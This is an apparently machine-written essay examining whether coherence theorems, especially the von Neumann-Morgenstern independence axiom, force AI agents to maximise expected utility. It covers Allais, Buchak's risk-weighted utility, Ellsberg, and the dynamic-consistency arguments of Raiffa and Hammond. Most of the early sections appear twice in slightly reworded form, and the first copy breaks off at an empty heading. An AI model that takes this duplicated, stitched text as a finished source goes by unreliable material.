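# Do coherence theorems show that AI agents must maximise expected utility?

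## Expected utility and the independence axiom

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent who follows it gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility. For each option, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by the outcome's probability and adds up the results, then chooses the option with the highest total. Economists have long used the theory to describe behaviour, with mixed success. Philosophers are more interested in whether an agent who chooses in some other way is making a mistake.

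People who try to predict how advanced AI systems will behave often appeal to "coherence theorems", results that connect expected-utility maximisation with a few simple conditions on preferences. Some of them make what is called the coherence argument, which says that an agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility will pursue dominated plans, meaning plans that do worse than another available plan in every state of the world, and that capable agents will therefore become expected-utility maximisers. The best-known of the theorems comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* gives the usual argument from this theorem to the conclusion, which is that anyone who violates its conditions can be exploited, and nobody wants that, so everybody must maximise expected utility. It treats three of the theorem's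 four conditions as relatively uncontroversial. The fourth, independence, gives expected utility its mathematical form and has drawn the most famous counterexamples.

### Prospects, preferences and the four axioms

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. A prospect, or lottery, is a probability distribution over final outcomes. A sure prospect has only one possible outcome. Prospects can have other prospects as prizes. XpY stands for the prospect that yields X with probability p and Y otherwise.

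Preference is a comparison between prospects. X ≻ Y means that the agent prefers X to Y, X ∼ Y means that the agent is indifferent between them, and X ≽ Y means that the agent either prefers X to Y or is indifferent. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), while many economists have identified preferences with the choices themselves.

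Von Neumann and Morgenstern published their axioms in 1944. In one common modern version they are:

- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The agent prefers one or is indifferent; there are no gaps.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Continuity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then there is some probability p such that Y ∼ XpZ. Some mixture of the best and the worst of the three is exactly as good as the middle one.
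- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ, for every prospect Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1.

Continuity rules out infinitely good and infinitely bad outcomes. Many people feel that $10 isn't worth any risk of death, but they would cross a road to pick up a $10 note.

The rationale for independence is that a lottery yields only one of its prizes, so the prizes can't affect each other the way foods eaten together can. Someone may reasonably prefer jam to mustard on toast but mustard to jam on a sausage, because each food changes how the other tastes. In a lottery, if the draw yields X or Y, the agent does not get Z, and if it yields Z, the choice between X and Y made no difference. So it seems that Z should not affect whether the agent prefers a chance of X or a chance of Y.

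### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Their theorem runs in both directions. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that

X ≽ Y exactly when the expected value of u under X is at least as great as under Y.

The function is unique up to scale and origin. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, gives another function that fits the same preferences equally well, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure the same temperatures. This result is a representation theorem, which means it shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be described as maximising some function.

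The construction of u shows what independence contributes. Suppose an agent choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Set u(Cardiff) = 1 and u(Amsterdam) = 0. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a gamble that gives Cardiff with some probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. If p is 3/4, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4, which so far means only that the agent is indifferent between Bangkok and that gamble.

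Now consider an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. Given the other axioms, independence lets us replace Bangkok with the equally good lottery without changing the value of the whole, whatever the other branch contains. This gives a one-half chance of a three-quarters chance of Cardiff. We then need reduction, the assumption that an agent values a multi-stage lottery the same as a one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. The theorem relies on this assumption, though it is rarely listed as a numbered axiom. By reduction, the prospect is worth the same as a 3/8 chance of Cardiff, which matches its expected utility of 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 0 = 3/8.

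The same substitution works for any prospect, so its value U obeys

U(XpY) = p·U(X) + (1 − p)·U(Y).

Expected utility is linear in probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from $1M to nothing lowers it by 0.01 × (u($1M) − u($0)), whether the agent started with a certainty of the million or a slim chance of it.

The theorem leaves a good deal open. The agent need not calculate anything, since the result concerns only how an observer can describe its preferences. Nor does it follow that u measures some real quantity such as strength of desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) separates the realists, who think that it does, from the formalists, for whom u is a convenient summary. Most importantly for the coherence argument, nothing in the proof implies that agents who violate the axioms lose anything. For an agent who breaks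 independence there is no such function u, and that is all. Any claim that such an agent is worse off, or irrational, needs a further argument. (The same goes for the other theorems that people cite in debates about AI.)

### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a set of choices in which many sensible people seem to violate independence. Here they are as draws from 100 numbered tickets, with the prizes in dollars where Allais used francs:

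| | 1 ticket | 10 tickets | 89 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| L2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| L3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

L1 gives one million for certain. L2 gives a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. L3 gives an 11% chance of one million and L4 a 10% chance of five million, and both otherwise give nothing. Many people prefer L1 to L2 and also prefer L4 to L3. A 1% risk of getting nothing seems serious to them when they could have a million for certain. When they will probably get nothing either way, one more percentage point of risk hardly matters to them, so they choose the larger prize.

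But without the last column of the table, L1 is identical to L3, and L2 to L4. The 89 tickets in that column pay the same in L1 as in L2, and the same in L3 as in L4, so under independence they should not affect the preference within either pair. Let A be $1M for sure and let B be a 10/11 chance of $5M, otherwise nothing. With p = 0.11, L1 is A with probability p and otherwise $1M, while L2 is B with probability p and otherwise $1M. L3 and L4 are the same two mixtures with $0 in place of the $1M. If A ≻ B, independence implies L3 ≻ L4. If B ≻ A, it implies L2 ≻ L1. Either way, independence rules out one of the two Allais preferences. Gustafsson points out that an agent with no preference between A and B would not violate this version of the axiom, though it would violate the stronger version on which X ≽ Y holds if and only if XpZ ≽ YpZ.

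No utility function makes an expected-utility maximiser prefer both L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. The first preference requires 0.11·u($1M) to be greater than 0.10·u($5M) + 0.01·u($0), and the second requires it to be less.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

One could reply that the outcomes need redescribing, since getting nothing after refusing a million is worse than just getting nothing. The philosopher Lara Buchak instead takes the preferences at face value and changes the theory. She starts by noting that people can turn down gambles for two different reasons. Consider two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for sure to an even chance of two cups or none. One cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy a second cup as much as the first, but cares a great deal about a guaranteed minimum. Expected utility theory can model both drinkers only with a utility function that flattens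 out as the number of cups increases.

That restriction also has odd consequences for money. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that an expected-utility maximiser who, at every level of wealth, refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large.

Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, begins by rewriting expected utility. Instead of averaging over outcomes, start with the utility of the worst outcome, which the agent is sure to get at least, and then add each improvement in utility multiplied by the chance of getting at least that much. The total is the same as before. Her change is to pass those chances through a risk function r. For outcomes x₁, x₂, …, xₙ ordered from worst to best,

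REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)],

where pᵢ is the chance of getting xᵢ or better. The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements that arrive only in a small share of cases count for much less than their probability, and the agent is cautious.

Her example is a choice between a dull, stable job with utility 4 and a start-up with a 20% chance of utility 1, 50% of 4, 29% of 6 and 1% of 7. The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, so an expected-utility maximiser chooses the start-up. With r(p) = p², the start-up is worth 1 + 0.64×3 + 0.09×2 + 0.0001×1 = 3.10, so the cautious agent takes the stable job.

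Now take an agent who cares only about money, with u equal to the square root of the sum in millions of dollars, and r(p) = p². Call it the running agent. Nothing has utility 0, $1M has utility 1 and $5M has utility 2.236. For L2 the calculation is:

0 + 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1.236 = 0.9801 + 0.0124 = 0.992.

The other three follow in the same way, and it is worth setting them beside the values of an expected-utility agent with the same u:

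| | Running agent | Expected-utility agent, same u |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 1 |
| L2 | 0.992 | 1.114 |
| L3 | 0.012 | 0.110 |
| L4 | 0.022 | 0.224 |

The running agent prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, which is the Allais pattern. The expected-utility agent prefers L2 to L1 and L4 to L3, each by a margin of 0.114. The margins are equal because expected utility is linear in the probabilities.

Moving from L1 to L2 and moving from L3 to L4 both add a 10% chance of $5M, which raises the running agent's valuation by 0.0124 each time. Both moves also cut the chance of getting at least $1M by one percentage point. From L1 to L2, that chance falls from 100% to 99%, which lowers the valuation by 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199. From L3 to L4, it falls from 11% to 10%, which lowers the valuation by 0.0121 − 0.0100 = 0.0021. The agent's preference reverses because the loss is more than nine times as large when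 the chance starts at 100%, so it outweighs the gain in the first move but not in the second.

Gustafsson's loophole does not apply to the agent in the running example either. The agent values B, a 10/11 chance of $5M, at 1.848 and A, a certain $1M, at 1, so it prefers B to A. Yet it prefers an 11% chance of A to an 11% chance of B when the remaining 89% yields $1M in both cases.

These preferences are far from arbitrary. Buchak proves a representation theorem for them from axioms strictly weaker than those for expected utility. The theorem yields a unique probability function, a unique risk function and a utility function unique up to scale and origin. Because r(p) = p² always rises with p, the agent in the running example never prefers a prospect that gives it a lower chance of reaching some level of wealth and no higher chance of reaching any other. But it is very cautious. Thoma and Weisberg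 note in *Risk writ large* (2017) that an agent with this risk function and utility linear in dollars would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299.

Thoma and Weisberg's main objection is that Buchak's theory may not explain ordinary people's Allais choices. A real person's "sure" million is not a sure outcome, since illness, lawsuits and luck can still affect how their life goes. Thoma and Weisberg took Buchak's own model of the choices, with utilities 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes, and spread each prize into a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. L2 then scored higher than L1, at 0.900 to 0.887, and the Allais pattern disappeared. It returned when they halved the spread and made the risk function slightly more cautious. I think this is a serious problem for Buchak's account of human choices, but it doesn't affect the agent in the running example, because the sums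 of money are stipulated to be that agent's final outcomes.

### Choices without known probabilities

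## Expected utility and the independence axiom

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent who follows it gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility. For each option, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by the outcome's probability and adds up the results, then chooses the option with the highest total. Economists have long used the theory to describe behaviour, with mixed success. Philosophers are more interested in whether an agent who chooses differently is making a mistake.

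That question also matters to people trying to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. They often appeal to "coherence theorems", which connect expected-utility maximisation with a few simple conditions on preferences. Some of them make the coherence argument: an agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility will pursue dominated plans, meaning plans that do worse than another available plan in every state of the world, so capable agents will become expected-utility maximisers. The best-known of the theorems comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* gives the usual route from it to the conclusion: anyone who violates the theorem's conditions can be exploited, nobody wants that, so everybody must maximise expected utility. The post treats three of the four conditions as relatively uncontroversial.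 The fourth, independence, gives expected utility its mathematical form and has drawn the most famous counterexamples.

### Prospects, preferences and the four axioms

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. A prospect, or lottery, is a probability distribution over final outcomes. A sure prospect has only one possible outcome. Prospects can also have other prospects as prizes. XpY is the prospect that yields X with probability p and Y otherwise.

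A preference compares two prospects. X ≻ Y means that the agent prefers X to Y, X ∼ Y means that the agent is indifferent between them, and X ≽ Y means that the agent either prefers X or is indifferent. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), while many economists have equated preferences with the choices themselves.

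Von Neumann and Morgenstern published their axioms in 1944. In one common modern version they are:

- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The agent prefers one or is indifferent; there are no gaps.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Continuity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then there is some probability p such that Y ∼ XpZ. Some mixture of the best and the worst of the three is exactly as good as the middle one.
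- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ, for every prospect Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1.

Continuity rules out infinitely good and infinitely bad outcomes. Many people feel that no chance of death, however small, is worth taking for $10, but the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 note.

The rationale for independence is that a lottery yields only one of its prizes. If the draw yields X or Y, then Z does not happen, and if it yields Z, the choice between X and Y made no difference. So it seems that Z should not affect whether the agent would rather have a chance of X or of Y. Someone may reasonably prefer jam to mustard on toast and mustard to jam on a sausage, but that is because the two foods are eaten together and affect each other.

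### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Their theorem runs in both directions. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that

X ≽ Y exactly when the expected value of u under X is at least as great as under Y.

The function is unique up to scale and origin. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, gives another function that fits the preferences equally well, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature. A proof that any agent who obeys certain axioms can be described as maximising some function is called a representation theorem.

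Constructing u shows what independence contributes. Suppose an agent choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can set u(Cardiff) = 1 and u(Amsterdam) = 0. By continuity, there is some chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, at which the agent is indifferent between this gamble and Bangkok for sure. If that chance is 3/4, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4. So far, this value means only that the agent is indifferent between Bangkok and that particular gamble.

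Suppose the agent faces an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. Given the other axioms, independence lets us replace Bangkok with the equally good lottery without changing the value of the whole, whatever the other branch contains. The agent then has a one-half chance of a three-quarters chance of Cardiff. Reduction is the assumption that an agent values a lottery played in stages the same as a one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. The theorem relies on this assumption, though it is rarely listed as a numbered axiom. By reduction, the prospect is worth the same as a 3/8 chance of Cardiff, which matches its expected utility of 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 0 = 3/8.

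The same substitution works for any prospect, so its value U obeys

U(XpY) = p·U(X) + (1 − p)·U(Y).

Expected utility is linear in probabilities, which means that moving one percentage point of probability from $1M to nothing lowers it by 0.01 × (u($1M) − u($0)), whether the agent started with a certainty of the million or a slim chance of it.

The theorem leaves a good deal open. The agent need not calculate anything, since the result concerns only how an observer can describe its preferences. Nor does it follow that u measures some real quantity such as strength of desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) distinguishes realists, who think that it does, from formalists, for whom u is a convenient summary. Most importantly for the coherence argument, nothing in the proof implies that agents who violate the axioms lose anything. For an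 agent who breaks independence there is no such function u, and that is all. Any claim that such an agent is worse off, or irrational, needs a further argument. (The same goes for the other theorems that people cite in debates about AI.)

### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a set of choices in which many sensible people seem to violate independence. Here they are as draws from 100 tickets, with the prizes in dollars where Allais used francs:

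| | 1 ticket | 10 tickets | 89 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| L2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| L3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

L1 is a million for certain. L2 is a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. L3 is an 11% chance of one million, and L4 is a 10% chance of five million. Many people prefer L1 to L2 and also prefer L4 to L3. To them, a 1% risk of getting nothing looks serious when the alternative is a guaranteed million. But when they will most likely get nothing either way, one more percentage point of risk hardly matters, so they choose the bigger prize.

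But L1 and L3 differ only in the last column of the table, as do L2 and L4. On the 89 tickets in that column, L1 pays the same as L2, and L3 the same as L4, so under independence those tickets should not matter. In the axiom's notation, let A be $1M for sure and let B be a 10/11 chance of $5M, otherwise nothing. With p = 0.11, L1 is A with probability p and otherwise $1M, while L2 is B with probability p and otherwise $1M. L3 and L4 are the same two mixtures with $0 in place of that last $1M. Independence implies L3 ≻ L4 if A ≻ B, and L2 ≻ L1 if B ≻ A, so either way it rules out one of the two Allais preferences. Gustafsson points out that an agent with no preference between A and B would not violate this version of the axiom, though it would violate the stronger version on which X ≽ Y if and only if XpZ ≽ YpZ.

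No choice of utilities makes both preferences consistent with maximising expected utility. An expected-utility maximiser prefers L1 to L2 only if 0.11·u($1M) is greater than 0.10·u($5M) + 0.01·u($0), and prefers L4 to L3 only if it is less.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

One could reply that the outcomes need redescribing, since getting nothing after refusing a million is worse than simply getting nothing. The philosopher Lara Buchak instead takes the preferences at face value and changes the theory. She starts from the idea that people can turn down gambles for two different reasons. Two coffee drinkers might both prefer one cup for sure to an even chance of two cups or none. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy every cup equally but cares a great deal about a guaranteed minimum. Expected utility theory must model both with a utility function that flattens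 as the number of cups increases.

That restriction also has odd consequences for money. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that an expected-utility maximiser who refuses, at every level of wealth, an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large.

Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, begins by rewriting expected utility. Instead of averaging over outcomes, start with the utility of the worst outcome, which the agent is sure to get at least, and then add each improvement in utility multiplied by the chance of getting at least that much. The total is the same as before. Her change is to pass those chances through a risk function r. For outcomes x₁, x₂, …, xₙ in order from worst to best,

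REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)],

where pᵢ is the chance of getting xᵢ or better. The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements that arrive only in a small share of cases count for much less than their probability, and the agent is cautious.

Her example is a choice between a dull, stable job with utility 4 and a start-up with a 20% chance of utility 1, 50% of 4, 29% of 6 and 1% of 7. The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, just above the job's 4, so an expected-utility maximiser joins the start-up. With r(p) = p², the start-up is worth 1 + 0.64×3 + 0.09×2 + 0.0001×1 = 3.10, so the cautious agent takes the stable job.

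Now take an agent who cares only about money, with u equal to the square root of the sum in millions of dollars, and r(p) = p². Call it the running agent. Nothing has utility 0, $1M has utility 1 and $5M has utility 2.236. For L2 the calculation is

0 + 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1.236 = 0.9801 + 0.0124 = 0.992.

The other three follow in the same way. The right-hand column gives the values for an expected-utility agent with the same u:

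| | Running agent | Expected-utility agent |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 1 |
| L2 | 0.992 | 1.114 |
| L3 | 0.012 | 0.110 |
| L4 | 0.022 | 0.224 |

The running agent prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, which is the Allais pattern. The expected-utility agent prefers L2 to L1 and L4 to L3. The margin is 0.114 in both cases because expected utility is linear in the probabilities.

The running agent's preferences reverse because it gives more than nine times as much weight to a one-percentage-point drop from certainty as to the same drop from 11%. Moving from L1 to L2 and moving from L3 to L4 both add a 10% chance of $5M, which raises the lottery's value to the agent by 0.0124 each time. Both moves also cut the chance of getting at least $1M by one percentage point. Between L1 and L2 that chance falls from 100% to 99%, which lowers the value by 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199. This is more than the gain, so the agent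 prefers L1. Between L3 and L4 the chance falls from 11% to 10%, which lowers the value by 0.0121 − 0.0100 = 0.0021. This is less than the gain, so the agent prefers L4.

Gustafsson's loophole doesn't apply to the agent in the running example either. The agent values B, a 10/11 chance of $5M, at 1.848 and A, a certain $1M, at 1, so it prefers B to A. Yet it prefers an 11% chance of A to an 11% chance of B when the remaining 89% pays $1M.

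These preferences are not arbitrary. Buchak proves a representation theorem for them from axioms strictly weaker than those for expected utility. The theorem yields a unique probability function, a unique risk function and a utility function unique up to scale and origin. Because p² always rises with p, the agent in our running example also never prefers a prospect that lowers its chance of reaching some level of wealth without raising its chance of reaching another. But the agent is very cautious. Thoma and Weisberg (2017) calculate in *Risk writ large* that an agent with this risk function, and utility linear in dollars, would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299.

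Their main objection is that the theory may not explain ordinary people's Allais choices. A real person who receives a "sure" million still faces illness, lawsuits and luck, so the final outcome is uncertain. Thoma and Weisberg took Buchak's own model of the choices, with utilities 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes, and replaced each fixed utility with a bell curve centred on it, with a standard deviation of 0.2. L2 then scored 0.900 and L1 0.887, so the Allais pattern disappeared. The pattern returned with half that spread and a slightly more cautious risk function. This looks like a serious problem for Buchak's account of human choices, but it does not affect the agent in the running example, whose final outcomes are stipulated to be the sums of money themselves.

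### The sure-thing principle and the Ellsberg urn

A lottery's probabilities are given, but most real decisions require agents to supply their own. The statistician Leonard Savage extended expected utility theory to such decisions in 1954. His counterpart of independence is the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same results in some event, the preference between them should depend only on what happens outside that event. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, revisit the story Savage used to introduce the principle. A businessman is unsure whether to buy a property before a presidential election. He finds that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win, so he should buy now, without knowing who will win.

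Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known violation in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather win $100 on red than on black, but would rather win $100 on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The two pairs of bets differ only in the payoff for yellow, which is the same for both bets in a pair, so the switch violates the sure-thing principle. No assignment of probabilities explains both preferences, since the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires black to be more likely than red. Ellsberg called such behaviour "deliberate and orderly", describing people as giving more weight to the worse possibilities when they know little about the odds. The running agent does not do this, because it has a definite probability for everything. If it thinks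 black and yellow equally likely, it is indifferent within each pair.

The running agent's choice of L1 over L2 does violate the businessman's reasoning, however. Both lotteries pay a million if the ticket is one of the 89. If the ticket is one of the other 11, the agent would rather hold L2, since it prefers B to A. By the agent's own preferences, L2 is therefore as good as L1 in the first case and better in the second.

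Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, gives a reason to doubt that this settles the matter in favour of expected utility. He finds that the strongest argument that moderate risk aversion is irrational depends on a case-by-case principle only slightly weaker than Savage's. Anyone who cares how good and bad results are spread across the cases already has grounds to reject a principle that considers each case separately. The popularity of the Allais choices does not show that they are rational, either. Ahmed remarks in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that a mismatch between Savage's theory and what people actually do may be irrelevant to what they ought to do.

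It would be more persuasive evidence of a mistake if the agent in the running example did badly by its own standards, for instance by paying for something it could have kept for free. This doesn't happen in one-off choices between L1 and L2, or between L3 and L4, so those choices leave open whether the agent is making a mistake.

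## How consistency over time leads to independence

The usual way to look for such a mistake is to spread a decision over time. An agent choosing between two complete lotteries judges them once. If a chance event comes before the choice, the agent can judge the same options both before and after the event, and the two judgements may differ. The main defence of independence starts from that possibility.

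### Decision trees and plans

A decision tree is a diagram of a problem with several steps, which branches from a single starting point. At a choice node, the agent picks the next branch. At a chance node, a random event with known probabilities determines the next branch. Every path ends in an outcome. A plan specifies which branch the agent will pick at each choice node it might reach.

The Allais tickets make a small tree. Somebody draws one of the 100 tickets, and then:

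- on 89 tickets, the agent gets C, which is $1M
- on the other 11, the agent reaches a choice node and picks either
  - S, the safe option, which is $1M for sure, or
  - R, the risky option, which is a 10/11 chance of $5M and otherwise nothing.

S and R are the prospects A and B from the discussion of Allais. The agent has two plans. "Take S if asked" leads to a million whatever happens, which is L1. "Take R if asked" gives each outcome the same probability as L2 does. The agent prefers L1 to L2, but it prefers R to S when those are the only options.

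### The three premises

**Dynamic consistency** means that the agent later carries out the plan it judged best at the start. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, more precisely requires that the options the agent finds acceptable at a node be exactly those its acceptable plans prescribed there. The condition allows an agent to change course when it learns something the decision tree left out.

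Lotito retells a case from the economist Peter Hammond in which this premise fails. A man is thinking of trying an addictive drug. He would most like to take it for a while and stop before it harms him, but he would rather never start than become an addict. He starts, planning to stop. When the time comes, he is addicted and prefers to carry on, so he doesn't do what he planned. The story involves no lotteries, so reduction isn't at issue. Separability holds too, because he would make the same choice if he had woken up addicted without ever having decided to start.

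**Separability** means that an agent's choice at a node in a decision tree depends only on what can still happen from there, not on branches the agent can no longer reach. We can test for it by giving the agent the part of the tree that starts at that node as a fresh problem. If the agent chooses differently than it did in the full tree, separability fails.

Suppose a contestant faces the ticket tree twice, once with $1M on the 89 tickets and once with nothing on them. She plans to take S in the first game and R in the second, and she follows her plan both times. She also values every lottery by its final probabilities alone. But the two games are identical from the choice node onwards, so her choice there depends on a prize she can no longer win.

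**Reduction**, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem needs, is the assumption that only the final probabilities matter in a lottery played in stages. Suppose a man who cares only about money would pay $20 for a one-in-four chance of $100 on a single draw, but only $15 for a ticket that pays $100 if two fair coins both land heads. He violates only reduction, because he makes no choice between the tosses and so has no plan to break and no reason to look back at closed branches.

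Segal (1990), in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, notes evidence that real people don't always respect reduction, though they do seem to respect a rule he calls compound independence. Under that rule, replacing a lottery inside a larger lottery with something the agent finds equally good doesn't change the value of the whole. The experiment in *When Allais meets Ulysses* tested all three premises on the same subjects, and the size of the probabilities played an important role in violations of reduction.

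In the argument below, I use "reduction" for two requirements that, as Lotito describes, the philosopher Edward McClennen separated. The first is that an agent rank plans by their final probabilities when a single choice at the start settles everything. The second is that it make no difference whether the agent settles everything at the start or acts node by node. Someone could accept the arithmetic of probabilities and still think that pressing a button now differs from intending to press it later.

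### From the premises to independence

Suppose an agent prefers R to S, but prefers "11% S, otherwise C" to "11% R, otherwise C". These preferences violate independence. Now suppose the agent is at the start of the ticket tree.

1. The plan to take S has the same final probabilities as "11% S, otherwise C", and the plan to take R has the same final probabilities as "11% R, otherwise C". By reduction, the agent judges the plan to take S better.
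2. One of the 11 tickets comes up. By dynamic consistency, the agent takes S.
3. At this node only S and R are still possible. By separability, the agent chooses as it would between S and R alone, so it takes R.

The agent can't do both. Anyone with these preferences therefore breaks at least one of the three premises.

The same argument works for other prospects and probabilities, not just the sums of money and the 11% in the example. Suppose the agent prefers X to Y, and take any third prospect Z and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the agent will face a choice between X and Y with probability p, and will otherwise get Z. By separability, X is the only acceptable option at the choice node. By dynamic consistency, the plan to take X is therefore the only acceptable plan at the start. By reduction, the agent prefers XpZ to YpZ, as the independence axiom requires.

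Lotito's exact version of dynamic consistency also removes the exception that Gustafsson found for Allais choosers with no preference between S and R. These agents would find both options acceptable at the node, so both plans should have been acceptable at the start, but they strictly prefer L1 to L2. This failure is milder, though, because they may well take S anyway.

An Allais chooser who prefers S to R when offered just those two can plan and choose consistently in the original ticket tree. Lotito's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, following Machina (1989), considers a second tree in which the 89 tickets pay nothing. Here the person plans to take R, because they prefer L4 to L3, but wants S on reaching the node. So every Allais chooser with a preference between S and R has a plan that conflicts with their later preference in one of the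 two trees, and for the running agent this happens only in the original.

### Raiffa's urn

Lotito describes how the decision theorist Howard Raiffa put the argument as two questions in 1968. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If you draw an orange ball, you get a prize Q. If you draw a white ball, you choose between a million dollars and a 10/11 chance of five million. At 8:55 you must announce which you would take if the ball is white. At 9:00 you draw, and the ball is white. At 9:05 you choose.

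Raiffa asks whether your choice after a white ball would depend on what Q was, and whether the choice you announce at 8:55 would differ from the one you make at 9:05. Most people will want to answer no to both. But the announcement amounts to a choice between L1 and L2 if Q is $1M, and between L3 and L4 if Q is nothing. Anyone who answers no to both must therefore make matching choices in the two cases, so they can't make the Allais choices.

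Answering no to the question about Q commits you to separability, and answering no to the question about timing commits you to dynamic consistency. Raiffa doesn't ask about reduction, which we assume when we treat the 8:55 announcement as a choice between finished lotteries. With $1M as the orange prize, the agent in our running example would announce the sure million at 8:55. If it then asked for the gamble at 9:05, it would have to answer yes to the question about timing. If it kept to the million because of the prize it had missed, it would have to answer yes to the question about Q.

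I find it very natural to answer no to both questions. But many people find the Allais choices natural too, and someone who thinks it over and says that Q does matter hasn't contradicted themselves. Raiffa's questions show people what their Allais choices commit them to, and some will decide to keep the choices.

### Hammond's theorem

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, developed this kind of argument into a general theorem, which he later restated more briefly in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992). He does not begin with preferences. He begins with a behaviour norm, a rule that names at least one acceptable move at every choice node of every tree it covers. The norm must satisfy three axioms:

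- Unrestricted domain: the norm covers every logically possible finite tree whose outcomes come from a given set of consequences.
- Consistency in continuation subtrees: the norm prescribes the same moves at a node whether we treat that node as part of the whole tree or as part of a smaller tree that starts later.
- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same probability distributions over consequences achievable, then following the norm leads to the same distributions in both. The shape of the tree doesn't matter.

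Independence follows from these axioms when we compare the ticket tree with a tree in which the agent chooses immediately between "11% R, otherwise C" and "11% S, otherwise C". The same two distributions are achievable in both trees. Suppose the norm picks R over S when they are the only options. By consistency in subtrees, it also picks R at the choice node in the ticket tree, so following it there yields "11% R, otherwise C". By consequentialism, the norm must then pick that lottery in the other tree as well.

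The axioms also rule out cycles. Suppose the norm requires choosing X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. One tree offers all three options but puts Y and Z behind a later choice node. Anyone who reaches that node takes Y, so nobody ends up with Z. A second tree puts Z and X behind the later node, so nobody ends up with X, and a third puts X and Y there, so nobody ends up with Y. All three trees make the same options achievable, so by consequentialism they must have the same result. That result can't be X, Y or Z, but the norm has to prescribe something, so the cycle is impossible.

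Hammond concludes that behaviour reveals an ordering, meaning a complete and transitive ranking of prospects, and that this ordering satisfies independence. Completeness is easy to derive, since there must always be an acceptable move under the norm. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, builds it into his definitions and quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who wrote that "Abstention from a decision cannot exist." Arrow's claim is true of behaviour, but an agent that always does something may still have no view about how two of its options compare.

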